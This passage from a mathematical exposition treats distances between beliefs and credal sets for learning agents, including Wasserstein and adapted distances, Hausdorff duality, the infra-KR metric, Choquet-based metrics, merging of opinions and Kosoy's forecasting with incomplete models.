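Two beliefs that are close at the start can be far apart once the agent has observed something. Suppose μ and ν both give probability p to an opening w of length n. Let μ_w and ν_w be the beliefs about the remaining steps after the agent has seen w, with the clock restarted so that the next step counts as step 0. Then

W₁(μ_w, ν_w) ≤ W₁(μ, ν) / (p·γ^n).

The proof uses the tree of openings, where W₁(μ, ν) is the sum over all edges of edge length times the absolute difference in probability below the edge. The part of the tree below w is a copy of the whole tree, with lengths multiplied by γ^n and probabilities by p. Its edges therefore contribute p·γ^n·W₁(μ_w, ν_w) to the sum, and no other edge contributes a negative amount. If the beliefs differ only below w, the bound is an equality.

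For example, suppose both beliefs describe ten fair coin tosses and agree about everything that follows unless all ten land heads, in which case they disagree completely from the next step on. For γ = 0.9, the KR distance between them is 0.9^10/2^10, or about 0.0003. After ten heads, the distance between the updated beliefs is 1, the maximum.

The bound weakens quickly as the agent gains experience, because long openings have small probabilities. With fair coin tosses and γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(p·γ^n) is (2/0.9)^n. After 20 tosses, it is about 8.6 million.

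Large gaps between updated beliefs are rare, however. If μ and ν agree about the first n steps, only edges below depth n contribute to the sum, so

Σ μ(w)·W₁(μ_w, ν_w) = W₁(μ, ν)/γ^n, summed over all openings w of length n.

The average gap after n steps is therefore only 1/γ^n times the original distance. This is consistent with the bound of 2D on the agent's loss, which is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability as judged from the start. In an unlikely situation, the agent can lose everything it had left to gain without violating that bound.

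Dolera and Mainini, in *Lipschitz continuity of probability kernels in the optimal transport framework*, keep the model fixed and study how far the updated belief moves when the data change slightly, for example because of measurement error. For continuous data, they bound the movement by a constant times the change in the data, but only under regularity conditions, which include limits on how sharply the probability density varies with the data.

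### Small signals in continuous observations

The history metric treats any two unequal observations as completely different. For readings such as temperatures, we would rather count 20 and 20.001 degrees as close, but a metric that does so creates a new problem.

*The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance* (Larsson, Park and Wiesel, 2025) gives an example of two processes with two steps each. In both, the second observation is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first observation is always 0 in the first process, while in the second process it is ε before +1 and −ε before −1. Shifting the first observation by ε turns one process into the other, so the KR distance between them is ε.

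Suppose an agent sees the first observation and wins 1 if it correctly guesses the second. In the first process, no policy wins more than half the time on average. In the second, the agent can always win by guessing the sign of the first observation, however small ε is.

This is consistent with the value bound. If the histories include the guesses, the policy "guess the sign" yields two beliefs that are far apart, so D is large. Closeness of the observations alone does not generally imply that D is small, but with the history metric it does when the agent's actions don't influence the observations. A policy then adds actions to both processes by the same rule, which leaves every TV(m) unchanged, so D equals the KR distance between the observation sequences.

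Adapted Wasserstein distances fix the problem by allowing only bicausal couplings, which pair the next observations at each step using only what has already happened in the two processes. The plan that gives the small distance in the example is not bicausal, because it pairs the path (0, +1) with (ε, +1) and so uses the second observation to decide how to pair the first. Once a bicausal coupling has paired 0 with ε, the next observation is a fair coin toss in one process and certainly +1 in the other, so the two observations are 1 apart on average. The adapted distance adds up the distances at the two steps, so it is 1 + ε.

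This restriction is the right one because it lets an agent in the second process use a good policy for the first. At each step, the agent uses the coupling to draw an imaginary observation from the first process, given what it has really seen, and acts as the policy prescribes for the imaginary history. Because the coupling is bicausal, the agent never needs to know the future. If the payoff is L-Lipschitz in the observations for any fixed actions, the agent loses on average at most L times the expected distance between the two observation sequences under the coupling. The optimal values in the two processes therefore differ by at most L times the adapted distance.

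*All Adapted Topologies are Equal* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) proves that several independently invented notions of closeness between processes have the same convergent sequences as the adapted distance. One of them comes from optimal stopping, where an agent watches a process and chooses when to stop. It is the weakest notion of convergence under which the optimal value converges in every such problem with bounded continuous payoffs. The paper also gives a recursive formula for the adapted distance, which works backwards from the last step and solves a transport problem between the next-step distributions for each pair of pasts. The equation for bisimulation metrics has the same form, so those metrics also distinguish a coin that has already landed from one that nobody has tossed.

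Adapted distances are harder to estimate from data. Larsson and colleagues note that the empirical belief may not converge to the truth in the adapted distance. If observations are continuous, no two sampled paths start with exactly the same value, so in the empirical belief the first observation reveals the whole path, like the tiny signal in the example. Rounding the observations to a grid that gets finer as the sample grows restores convergence. Another option is to add Gaussian noise to both processes before comparing them. For distributions with thin enough tails, the error then falls like 1/√n, although the constant may grow exponentially with the dimension. With a fixed amount of noise, the same sequences converge as in the ordinary distance, because the noise hides any signal that is small enough.

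Noise in an agent's own sensors can help in the same way. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, consider an agent that sees a system's state only through measurements and starts from a wrong prior. The optimal cost need not converge when the priors converge weakly to the true one, but under mild conditions it does when they converge in total variation. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) reports that weak convergence is enough for robustness if the distribution of measurements changes continuously, in total variation, with the state. A sensor with Gaussian noise meets this condition, but an exact sensor does not.

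With finitely many possible observations, the ordinary and adapted distances have the same convergent sequences. To show this, we can build a bicausal coupling that keeps the two histories identical for as long as possible. After a shared opening, they separate at the next step with probability equal to the total variation distance between the two next-step predictions. Averaged over openings of length n, this probability is at most TV(n) + TV(n + 1), where TV(n) is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the first n observations. The histories therefore separate within the first m steps with probability at most (2m − 1)·TV(m). If the KR distance tends to zero, so does TV(m) for every m, and hence so does the expected distance under this coupling. *Bounding adapted Wasserstein metrics* (2024) cites a related theorem of Eckstein and Pammer that total variation and its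 adapted version are equivalent metrics.

The two distances can still differ for a particular pair of beliefs. Suppose one process always starts with a, followed by x or y with equal probability, while the other produces "a, x" or "b, y" with equal probability. An ordinary coupling can make both processes produce the same sequence with probability 1/2, but a bicausal one can do so with probability at most 1/4.

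## Distances between sets of beliefs

An agent that does not trust any single belief can use a credal set as its hypothesis, so a theory of such agents needs a distance between sets. The Hausdorff distance builds one from any distance between points. For credal sets A and B on a compact space, let r(A, B) be the greatest KR distance from a belief in A to the nearest belief in B:

r(A, B) = max over μ in A of (min over ν in B of W₁(μ, ν)).

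The Hausdorff distance d_H(A, B) is the larger of r(A, B) and r(B, A). It is the greatest distance from a belief in either set to the nearest belief in the other.

Suppose heads and tails are at distance 1, so that coins with biases p and q are |p − q| apart. Let A contain the biases from 0.4 to 0.6, and B those from 0.3 to 0.6. Every bias in A is also in B, so r(A, B) = 0. The bias in B farthest from A is 0.3, and the nearest bias in A is 0.4, so r(B, A) = 0.1. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 0.1.

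The one-sided distance r(A, B) is zero exactly when B contains A. If a coin's true bias is 0.3 and the hypothesis B allows that bias, the one-sided distance from the truth to B is zero. But the Hausdorff distance between them is 0.3, because B also allows a bias of 0.6. So a hypothesis can be true without being close to the truth in the Hausdorff distance.

### Duality for credal sets

Write M_A(f) for the largest expectation of f under any belief in A. On a compact space,

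d_H(A, B) = max |M_A(f) − M_B(f)|, over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

The smallest expectation of f over A is −M_A(−f), so the formula also holds with smallest expectations in place of largest ones. The Hausdorff distance is therefore the largest difference, over all 1-Lipschitz payoffs, between the worst-case expected values over A and B. For an L-Lipschitz payoff, the difference is at most L·d_H(A, B).

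In the coin example, a payoff of 1 on heads has a worst-case expectation of 0.4 for one set and 0.3 for the other, a difference of 0.1. Its best-case expectation is 0.6 for both sets. To find the same difference with best-case expectations, we need a payoff of 1 on tails, which gives 0.6 and 0.7.

One half of the theorem has a short proof. Given a 1-Lipschitz f, let μ be a belief in A with E_μ[f] = M_A(f). Some ν in B is within d_H(A, B) of μ, so E_ν[f], and therefore M_B(f), is at least M_A(f) − d_H(A, B). Exchanging A and B shows that M_A(f) is at least M_B(f) − d_H(A, B).

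For the other half, fix a belief μ in A. By duality for single beliefs, its distance to B is

min over ν in B of (max over f of (E_μ[f] − E_ν[f])).

This is the value of a game in which one player chooses ν and an opponent then chooses f, knowing ν. By the minimax theorem, the opponent does equally well moving first if both players choose from compact convex sets and the payoff is continuous and linear, up to constants, in each choice. B is such a set, and so is the set of 1-Lipschitz functions that are zero at a fixed point. We can therefore exchange the minimum and the maximum, which gives

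max over f of (E_μ[f] − M_B(f)).

The exchange allows us to use a single test function for all ν in B instead of a different one for each ν. Maximising over μ in A gives r(A, B) = max (M_A(f) − M_B(f)). The same argument gives r(B, A), and the larger of the two is the right-hand side of the theorem.

An example from Wild and colleagues has three outcomes x, y and z at distance 1 from one another. Let A contain all mixtures of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 1/3, 0), and let B contain all mixtures of (0, 2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 0, 2/3). The belief (2/3, 1/3, 0) is at distance 2/3 from both endpoints of B, but only 1/2 from their midpoint. The Hausdorff distance between A and B is also 1/2. The function with values 1, 1/2 and 0 at x, y and z certifies this distance, since its largest expectation is 5/6 over A and 1/3 over B.

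The theorem requires convex sets. If A contains only the two point masses at heads and tails, and B contains all their mixtures, every function has the same largest expectation over A and B. Yet the fair-coin belief in B is at distance 1/2 from each belief in A.

### Mixtures, and hypotheses about what is possible

The theorem makes some distances easy to compute. Let pA + (1 − p)C be the set of mixtures pμ + (1 − p)κ with μ in A and κ in C. The largest expectation of f over this set is p·M_A(f) + (1 − p)·M_C(f). If we mix B with C in the same way, the terms from C cancel when we subtract one largest expectation from the other, so the distance between the mixed sets is p·d_H(A, B).

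Robust statisticians use a special case called ε-contamination, which starts from a single belief μ and allows any other belief to replace a fraction ε of it. Contaminating μ and ν in this way gives two credal sets whose distance is (1 − ε)·W₁(μ, ν).

Other hypotheses specify only which outcomes are possible. For a closed set K of outcomes, the matching credal set contains every belief that gives K probability 1. The distance between two such credal sets equals the Hausdorff distance between the sets of outcomes. It cannot be larger, because we can move each belief's probability to the nearest outcomes in the other set, and point masses show that it cannot be smaller.

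The earlier hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is 0 has this form. Say it restricts the bits at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and a weaker hypothesis restricts only those before an even step T. Every sequence that the weaker hypothesis allows agrees with one that the stronger hypothesis allows for at least the first T steps. If the sequence has a 1 at step T, none agrees with it for longer. The distance between the two sets is therefore γ^T, although both leave infinitely many bits completely unpredictable.

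### The 2025 duality theorem and its relatives

Wild and colleagues prove the theorem for convex sets of beliefs on any metric space of diameter at most 1, even if the space is not compact. Their proof uses a separating hyperplane instead of a minimax theorem. If every belief in B is more than ε away from μ, then B and the ball of radius ε around μ are disjoint convex sets, so some hyperplane separates them. The hyperplane corresponds to a Lipschitz function, which is rescaled to give the test function.

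This version covers histories with countably many possible observations. It also covers the hypothesis that anything may be observed, even though its credal set is not compact in this case.

We can also describe the Hausdorff distance using transport plans. We choose a convex set of couplings, rather than a single one, whose first marginals make up A and whose second marginals make up B, and take the largest expected distance in that set. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest lower bound of this value over all such sets. Both sides of the duality therefore use the same summary, the largest expectation. Wild and colleagues call this agreement generalised Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality and ask which other summaries have it.

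The smallest root mean square distance over all couplings of two beliefs does not, in general, equal the largest difference between their expected values of a 1-Lipschitz test function. For two outcomes at distance 1 and the beliefs (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), the smallest root mean square distance is about 0.58, but the expected values differ by at most 1/3.

The Lévy–Prokhorov metric satisfies a duality of this kind, although no class of test functions gives it through differences in expectation. Wild and colleagues replace the expectation of f with the smallest ε for which f exceeds ε with probability at most ε. The largest difference in this quantity between two distributions, over all 1-Lipschitz functions with values in [0, 1], equals the Lévy–Prokhorov distance between them.

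They also use the dual form to compute the Hausdorff distance between credal sets that each consist of the mixtures of finitely many beliefs on a finite space. For each pair of corners, one from each set, they solve two linear programmes whose unknowns are the values of f. The total work grows polynomially, whereas the method they describe for the original definition needs exponentially many linear programmes.

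The original definition can also be computed quickly. The distance from μ to B is a convex function of μ, so its maximum over A occurs at a corner of A. For each corner μ, a single linear programme finds the distance to B, with the transport plan and the mixing weights of ν as unknowns. The full calculation takes one programme for each corner of A and one for each corner of B. The main practical advantage of the dual form is therefore the certificate, a payoff on which the two hypotheses visibly disagree.

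### The infra-KR metric

Updating turns a credal set into an infradistribution, a set of pairs (m, b) as introduced earlier. The first element, m, is a non-negative measure, and b is a non-negative constant that accounts for payoffs in histories the observation ruled out. We write h(f) for the worst-case expectation of f, which is the greatest lower bound of m(f) + b over the pairs in the set.

The set of pairs is closed and convex, and it contains (m, b + c) whenever it contains (m, b) and c is positive. Appel and Kosoy normalise the set so that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. A credal set corresponds to an infradistribution whose pairs are all (μ, b) with μ in the credal set and b ≥ 0. In this case, h(f) is the smallest expectation of f over the credal set.

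To compare two infradistributions, they define the infra-KR metric as

d(h, h′) = sup |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖),

over all bounded Lipschitz functions f. Lip(f) is the smallest Lipschitz constant of f, and ‖f‖ is its largest absolute value. For single beliefs, dividing f by a constant divides the difference in expectations by the same constant, so the formula reduces to the bounded KR distance.

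For general infradistributions, h(2f) need not equal 2h(f), and large functions can reveal differences that small ones miss. This happens even when X has only one point, so that a function is just a number t. Let h come from the pair (1, 0), and h′ from the pairs (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). Then

h(t) = t and h′(t) = min(t, (t + 1)/2).

The two functionals agree for every t up to 1, but h(3) = 3 and h′(3) = 2. For t above 1, the ratio in the definition is (t − 1)/(2t), which approaches 1/2 as t grows, so the infra-KR distance is 1/2. The 1 in the denominator prevents the metric from magnifying small differences on tiny functions.

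The use of Lipschitz functions to compare functionals predates infra-Bayesianism. *Complete Quasi-Metrics for Hyperspaces, Continuous Valuations, and Previsions* (2017) studies a distance of this kind for previsions, which are functionals that generalise expectations. In the underlying spaces, the distance from x to y may differ from the distance from y to x.

### Agreement with the Hausdorff distance

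Appel and Kosoy first check that the infra-KR metric is a metric. The main step is to show that functionals which agree on all bounded Lipschitz functions agree on all bounded continuous ones. They then prove that the infra-KR distance is at least the Hausdorff distance between the sets of pairs, and at most twice it. Here the distance between two pairs (m, b) and (m′, b′) is ‖m − m′‖ + |b − b′|, with the KR norm for the measures.

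The factor of two is unnecessary. Suppose the sets are at Hausdorff distance δ, and choose a pair (m, b) for which m(f) + b is as close as we like to h(f). The other set contains a pair (m′, b′) at distance at most δ, or as close to δ as we like. Changing the pair changes the value of f by at most

max(Lip(f), ‖f‖)·‖m − m′‖ + |b − b′|,

which is at most max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖)·δ. So h′(f) exceeds h(f) by no more than this, and by symmetry the infra-KR distance is at most δ.

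On a compact space, the minimax argument also gives the reverse inequality. The opponent now chooses a 1-Lipschitz function g with values in [−1, 1] and a weight s in [−1, 1] for the constant. If s is positive, this is equivalent to testing with g/s and multiplying the result by s. Since s may be small, g/s may be large, so the definition of the metric must allow large functions.

For credal sets, h(cf) = c·h(f) for every positive c, so it is enough to consider small functions. Adding a constant to f also changes both worst-case expectations by the same amount. The infra-KR distance between two credal sets therefore equals d_H on any space of diameter at most 2, such as the space of histories.

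### Limits of infradistributions

Appel and Kosoy prove that the space of infradistributions is complete, so every Cauchy sequence of infradistributions converges to an infradistribution. The space of signed measures is not complete under the KR norm, but the pairs here contain only non-negative measures. They take the limit of the sets in the Hausdorff distance and check that it is still convex, closed and normalised.

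Convergence also does not depend on the metric on X, as long as the metrics compared are complete and have the same convergent sequences of points. This is automatic for convergence of compact sets in the Hausdorff distance. Infradistributions are not compact, because b can be arbitrarily large, so the proof cuts them off at a maximum b and treats the part above the cut separately. The distances themselves still depend on the metric, as they do for single beliefs.

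If hₙ converges to h in the infra-KR metric, then hₙ(f) converges to h(f) for every bounded continuous f. The converse holds for single beliefs but not for infradistributions, and a one-point space is again enough for a counterexample. Let hₙ come from the pairs (1, 0) and (1/2, n), so that

hₙ(t) = min(t, t/2 + n).

For any fixed t, hₙ(t) = t once n is at least t/2, so hₙ converges to h(t) = t on every function. But for every n, the ratio |hₙ(t) − t|/t approaches 1/2 as t grows, so the distance between hₙ and h is always 1/2. The extra pair affects only payoffs above 2n, but the metric includes those payoffs too.

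This failure depends on constants that grow without limit. Credal sets need no constants above zero, and the converse holds for them on a compact space. The earlier proof for single beliefs also works for credal sets, because changing a function by at most ε everywhere changes its worst-case expectation over any credal set by at most ε.

### The space of credal sets is compact

If X is compact, the credal sets on X form a compact space. The proof starts with a finite list of beliefs such that every belief on X is within ε of one on the list. Given a credal set A, we keep the listed beliefs within ε of A and let A′ be the set of all their mixtures.

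Every belief in A is within ε of a belief in A′ by the choice of the list. Conversely, each belief in A′ is a mixture of listed beliefs, each of which is within ε of some belief in A. Mixing those beliefs in A with the same weights gives a belief in A within ε of the one in A′. So d_H(A, A′) ≤ ε, and since a finite list has finitely many subsets, finitely many credal sets approximate all the others to within ε. Together with completeness, this proves compactness.

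Infradistributions in general do not form a compact space. Appel and Kosoy prove that a family of them has compact closure exactly when it meets three conditions:

- The total mass of the measures has a common upper bound.
- For every ε, some compact subset of X contains all but ε of the mass of every measure in the family.
- For every ε, there is a level at which we can cut off the constants b of every member while moving it by at most ε.

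The sequence hₙ above violates the last condition. Cutting off the constants below n removes the extra pair and moves hₙ by 1/2.

When X is complete and separable, so is the space of infradistributions, which lets us define infradistributions over infradistributions. Infra-Bayesian models describe uncertain transitions from one state to the next using infrakernels, which map points to infradistributions. With a mild limit on the constants, the infrakernels are exactly the bounded maps that are continuous in the infra-KR metric.

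### Comparing only the probabilities of events

Another approach starts from the probabilities of events. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any belief in a credal set gives it. Lower probabilities need not be additive. If a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, heads and tails each have lower probability 0.4, and these sum to 0.8 rather than 1.

Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, compare capacities, a broader class that includes lower probabilities. A capacity gives each event a number between 0 and 1, gives the empty event 0 and the whole space 1, never gives an event less than one of its parts, and meets a continuity condition. Since capacities need not be additive, they replace the expectation with the Choquet integral. For a capacity c and a bounded function f, this is

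min f + ∫ c(f ≥ t) dt, for t from min f to max f,

with greatest lower and least upper bounds if f does not attain its minimum and maximum. For an ordinary belief, it equals the expectation. The distance between two capacities is the largest difference between their Choquet integrals over a chosen class of functions.

The Choquet integral of a lower probability never exceeds the worst-case expectation over the credal set. Chau and colleagues state that the two are equal when the lower probability is 2-monotone, which means that

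c(E ∪ F) + c(E ∩ F) ≥ c(E) + c(F) for all events E and F.

Equality also requires the credal set to contain every belief that satisfies the bounds. The set B in the three-outcome example does not. Its beliefs give x a probability between 0 and 1/3, y between 0 and 2/3, and z between 1/3 and 2/3. The belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) satisfies these bounds but is not in B.

Let B⁺ be the set of all beliefs that satisfy the bounds. B and B⁺ have the same lower probability for every event, and that lower probability is 2-monotone. The payoff with values 0, 1/2 and 1 at x, y and z has a Choquet integral of 1/2, which is also its worst-case expectation over B⁺, but every belief in B gives it an expectation of 2/3.

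Any distance based only on lower probabilities is therefore zero between B and B⁺, but their Hausdorff distance is 1/6. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) raises the same objection to measures built from lower and upper probabilities. The difference between B and B⁺ matters for an infra-Bayesian agent, which would accept a guaranteed payment of 0.6 in place of this payoff under B⁺ but refuse it under B.

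The two approaches agree for ε-contaminated beliefs, since the distance between Choquet integrals with 1-Lipschitz test functions is again (1 − ε)·W₁(μ, ν). Chau and colleagues note that no general Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem yet connects their distance to a transport problem for lower probabilities.

They also define a lower Dudley metric, using test functions whose Lipschitz constant and largest absolute value sum to at most 1. They conclude that it captures convergence of the Choquet integral of every bounded continuous function. The theorem they cite requires the test functions to be dense among all bounded continuous functions, but these are not, because none has a value above 1. The conclusion is still correct on a compact space, because multiples of the test functions are dense there and the proof for ordinary beliefs carries over.

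Unlike the other two distances, a distance between capacities can measure how far a lower probability is from the matching upper probability, which gives each event its largest probability in the credal set. The Hausdorff distance cannot measure this gap because it compares credal sets, and both probabilities come from the same one. Chau and colleagues use the gap as a measure of ignorance. With events as test functions, the gap is 0.2 for the coin with bias between 0.4 and 0.6, and ε for an ε-contaminated belief on a space with enough outcomes.

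In their experiments, ten trained classifiers formed the credal set, and the system declined to answer the cases where the gap was widest. Accuracy on the remaining cases was about as high as with the generalised Hartley measure, an established measure of ignorance, and higher than with an entropy-based measure.

Only the infra-KR metric compares hypotheses after an update, when the measures have different totals and the constants matter. But it excludes some very broad hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy require almost all of an infradistribution's behaviour to depend on a compact set of outcomes, which rules out complete ignorance over infinitely many separated observations. The theorem of Wild and colleagues covers that case.

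### Fixing only a topology

Convergence does not depend on the metric on X, so we can define it without one. For compact sets, this gives the Vietoris topology. Any finite collection of open sets defines a neighbourhood, which consists of the compact sets that lie inside their union and meet each of them. Appel and Kosoy prove that a modified version of this topology, which also controls the constants, gives the same convergence as the infra-KR metric.

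Work on infra-Bayesian logic, a formal language for describing hypotheses, fixes only a topology, which is enough to ask whether an operation on hypotheses is continuous. Combining two hypotheses with "and", for example, intersects their sets, and this operation is not continuous. With three outcomes at distance 1 from each other, let C contain the mixtures of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let Aₙ contain the mixtures of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1 − 1/n, 1/n). The distance between Aₙ and C is 1/n, so Aₙ converges to C. But Aₙ ∩ C contains only the point mass (1, 0, 0) for every n, so it does not converge to C ∩ C, which is C.

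We need a metric to say that one hypothesis is within 0.01 of another, to give a rate of convergence, or to bound the error in a worst-case payoff by a multiple of the distance.

Without a metric, we also lose arguments that depend on distances shrinking by a fixed factor. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) studies random processes whose transition rule is known only to belong to some family. Suppose every rule in the family multiplies the KR distance between any two beliefs by at most c < 1. If we apply all the rules to two credal sets, we can pair beliefs that came from nearby starting points under the same rule. The Hausdorff distance between the resulting sets, including all their mixtures and limits, is then at most c times the original distance. Banach's fixed-point theorem then gives a unique stationary set of beliefs.

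## Forecasts that converge to a set of beliefs

An agent whose hypotheses are credal sets has to learn which of them are true. For ordinary beliefs, the classical result is a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. A forecaster watches an infinite sequence of observations with distribution μ and predicts it with a belief ξ, updated by Bayes' rule. Suppose μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, meaning that every event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. Then, with probability one under μ, the total variation distance between the updated versions of ξ and μ, taken over all events about the remaining future, tends to zero. Statisticians call this merging of opinions.

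QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the full proof, which tracks Zₙ, the probability μ gave to the first n observations divided by the probability ξ gave them. Absolute continuity ensures that Zₙ converges to a positive, finite limit Z. After n observations, the density of the updated μ relative to the updated ξ is Z/Zₙ, which tends to 1, so the two updated beliefs become nearly equal.

If ξ is a mixture that gives μ a weight w > 0 (a "grain of truth"), then ξ(A) ≥ w·μ(A) for every event A, so μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ. A Bayesian who gives positive weight to each of countably many hypotheses therefore merges with whichever one is true. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that absolute continuity is also necessary for merging if ξ gives every finite sequence of observations positive probability.

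### Why absolute continuity is demanding

QuantEcon simulates two forecasters who watch the same coin. One's prior is concentrated on low biases and the other's on high ones, so their first forecasts for heads are 0.11 and 0.89. The true bias is 0.65. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about 0.01. The total variation distance between their beliefs about the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, and it continues to fall towards zero.

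Although the two forecasters' beliefs merge with each other, each stays at total variation distance 1 from the truth forever. Both priors spread their probability smoothly over the biases, so both give the exact value 0.65 probability 0. The event "the long-run frequency of heads is 0.65" therefore has probability 1 under the truth and 0 under both forecasters' beliefs, whatever they have seen.

Small errors can also add up over an infinite future. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a coin is fair, but toss m lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε_m, independently of the other tosses. By a theorem of Kakutani, the true distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the forecast exactly when the sum of the squared errors is finite. The sum is finite if ε_m = 1/(4m), so the forecast merges with the truth. If ε_m = 1/(4√m), the sum is infinite, and the total variation distance over the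 remaining tosses is always 1, even though the error on the next toss goes to zero.

### Weak merging

Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and strong merging of opinions*, extended Blackwell and Dubins' work to study convergence to equilibrium in infinite games. A player who discounts future payoffs has little use for predictions about the infinitely remote future, so their notion of weak merging requires only that, for every fixed k, the total variation distance between the updated beliefs about the next k observations tends to zero with probability one under the truth.

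When there are finitely many possible observations, the bounds from the tree formula imply that beliefs merge weakly exactly when the KR distance between the updated beliefs about the remaining observations converges to zero. Here the remaining observations are renumbered so that the next one counts as the first.

Forecasts merge weakly if their errors for the next observation tend to zero with probability one. The error over the next k steps is at most the expected sum of the k one-step errors. The conditional expectations of these errors then tend to zero too, and so does their sum, because k is fixed. The forecaster who is certain of a fair coin therefore merges weakly with the coin for which the one-step errors are 1/(4√m).

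A single prior can merge weakly with far more beliefs than the countably many that a grain of truth covers. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, shows that one prior can merge weakly with every sequence of independent draws from a fixed distribution and with every Markov process of any order. His general criterion uses conditioning rules, which sort all finite histories into finitely many classes. For a first-order Markov process, the last observation determines the class. Some prior merges weakly with every belief in a set exactly when there is a countable list of rules such that, for each belief in the set and each ε > 0, some rule on the list eventually determines the next-step probabilities to within ε.

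No prior merges weakly with every belief. For any forecaster of bits, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the one the forecaster thinks less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. If the truth is the point mass on this sequence, the forecaster's one-step error is always at least 1/2.

If a forecaster ξ has a grain of truth, with weight w on the true distribution μ, then the KL divergence of μ from ξ over the first n observations is at most log(1/w) for every n. This divergence is the expected sum of the one-step divergences, so by Pinsker's inequality the expected sum of the squared one-step total variation errors is at most ½·log(1/w). With w = 1/1000, the expected number of steps with an error of 0.1 or more is at most about 345.

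These results hold with probability one, but they leave open which sequences the forecasts converge on. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, answer this for computable beliefs about bits that give every finite sequence positive probability. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if, roughly, it passes every statistical test for μ that an algorithm can carry out. They prove that the Martin-Löf random sequences are exactly those on which the one-step KL divergences have a finite sum for every computable ξ whose total divergence from μ stays bounded in expectation. Also requiring the limit of that expected divergence to be a computable number gives a weaker notion, Schnorr randomness. Their results for merging over the infinite future are to appear in a companion article.

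Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor mixes all computable hypotheses. Its one-step forecasts converge with probability one whenever the truth is computable, but not on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Nobody has yet characterised the sequences on which they do converge.

### Incomplete models

Weak merging still requires the forecast to approach the truth. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) weakens this requirement to allow for truths that are too complex to predict. An incomplete model is a convex set M of beliefs about infinite sequences of observations, and it is true if it contains μ. One example is the model that every observation is an odd number. Another contains every belief that, at every step, gives each of three possible observations a probability of at least 0.1. This second model is true for any process seen through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random reading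 30% of the time.

Given any finite list of observations, a forecaster F produces a belief about the whole sequence. This belief must give probability one to the observations already made, but F's forecasts need not come from updating a single prior. Comparing them with a model M after n observations requires an updated model Mₙ. When there are finitely many possible observations, we update each belief in M that gave the past a positive probability, and take the closure of the resulting set. With continuous observations, a particular past usually has probability zero. In that case, Kosoy allows any closed, convex sets that contain the true updated belief with probability one and vary with the past in a way that preserves limits.

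The theorem states that for any countable family of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster such that, for every model M in the family and every truth μ in M,

d_n(F_n, M_n) → 0 with probability one under μ.

Here d_n is a rescaled KR metric. The distance from the forecast to the model is one-sided, so the forecast only has to approach some belief that the model contains. The environment may choose its next observation in response to the forecast, as long as it obeys the model.

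Several models in the family may be true at once, and the forecast then converges to each of them. This does not guarantee that it gets close to a belief that satisfies them all, because a point can be near two sets without being near their intersection. Adding all intersections of finitely many models to the family fixes this, and the family remains countable.

Updating a model does not remove beliefs that predicted badly. Let M contain all mixtures of a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the fair coin is still in M₁₀₀₀, because it gave those tosses a positive probability. Convergence to M therefore doesn't identify the coin. For the forecaster to tell the coins apart, the family needs a separate model for each. An infra-Bayesian update, by contrast, records how probable each belief made the past observations.

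### Restarting the clock

The metric has to change with n because each forecast covers the whole sequence, including the observations already made. After n observations, a forecast puts all its probability on sequences that begin with those observations. These sequences are at most γ^n apart in the history metric, so any two permitted forecasts are within γ^n of each other. With γ = 1/2 and n = 20, a forecast that the next observation is certain to be 0 and a forecast that it is certain to be 1 are less than a millionth apart. If the metric were fixed, every forecaster would therefore converge to every true model.

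Kosoy uses a separate metric on sequences for each n. For bits, the example in the paper is

ρ_n(x, x′) = 2^(n−m), where m is the first step at which x and x′ differ.

The metric ρ_n is 2^n times the history metric with γ = 1/2, so sequences that first differ at the next observation are at distance 1. The metric d_n is the largest difference in expectation over functions whose greatest absolute value and Lipschitz constant under ρ_n sum to at most 1. For two forecasts made after the same observations, d_n is at least half the KR distance with the clock restarted after those observations, and at most that distance. Kosoy notes that a forecaster who reported only beliefs about the future would not need the rescaling. Starting close to a model would not be enough, since updating can enormously magnify a small distance.

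The theorem allows any sequence of metrics that give the usual notion of convergence for sequences. We could use γₙ^(m−n) with γₙ rising towards 1, which would require the forecasts to be reliable over longer and longer periods. The forecaster depends on this choice, so its builder must fix the periods in advance.

### A rule for every second bit

Suppose bits arrive in pairs, and the second bit of each pair equals the first. The incomplete model contains every belief under which this rule is certain to hold. It does not constrain the first bits.

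Kosoy's theorem implies that, on every sequence that obeys the rule, the forecast probability that the next pair matches tends to 1. The same is true of the pair any fixed number of places ahead. Once the forecaster has seen the first bit of a pair, it becomes nearly certain of the second.

The KR distance from a forecast to this model is the expected value of γ^T, where T is the number of steps from now until the sequence first breaks the rule, and γ^T counts as zero if it never does. The closest sequence that obeys the rule agrees with the original until step T, so the distance between them is γ^T. If each future pair has an independent 1% chance of a mismatch and γ = 1/2, the KR distance before the next pair is about 0.007. For the forecasts to converge, the chance of a mismatch has to shrink towards zero.

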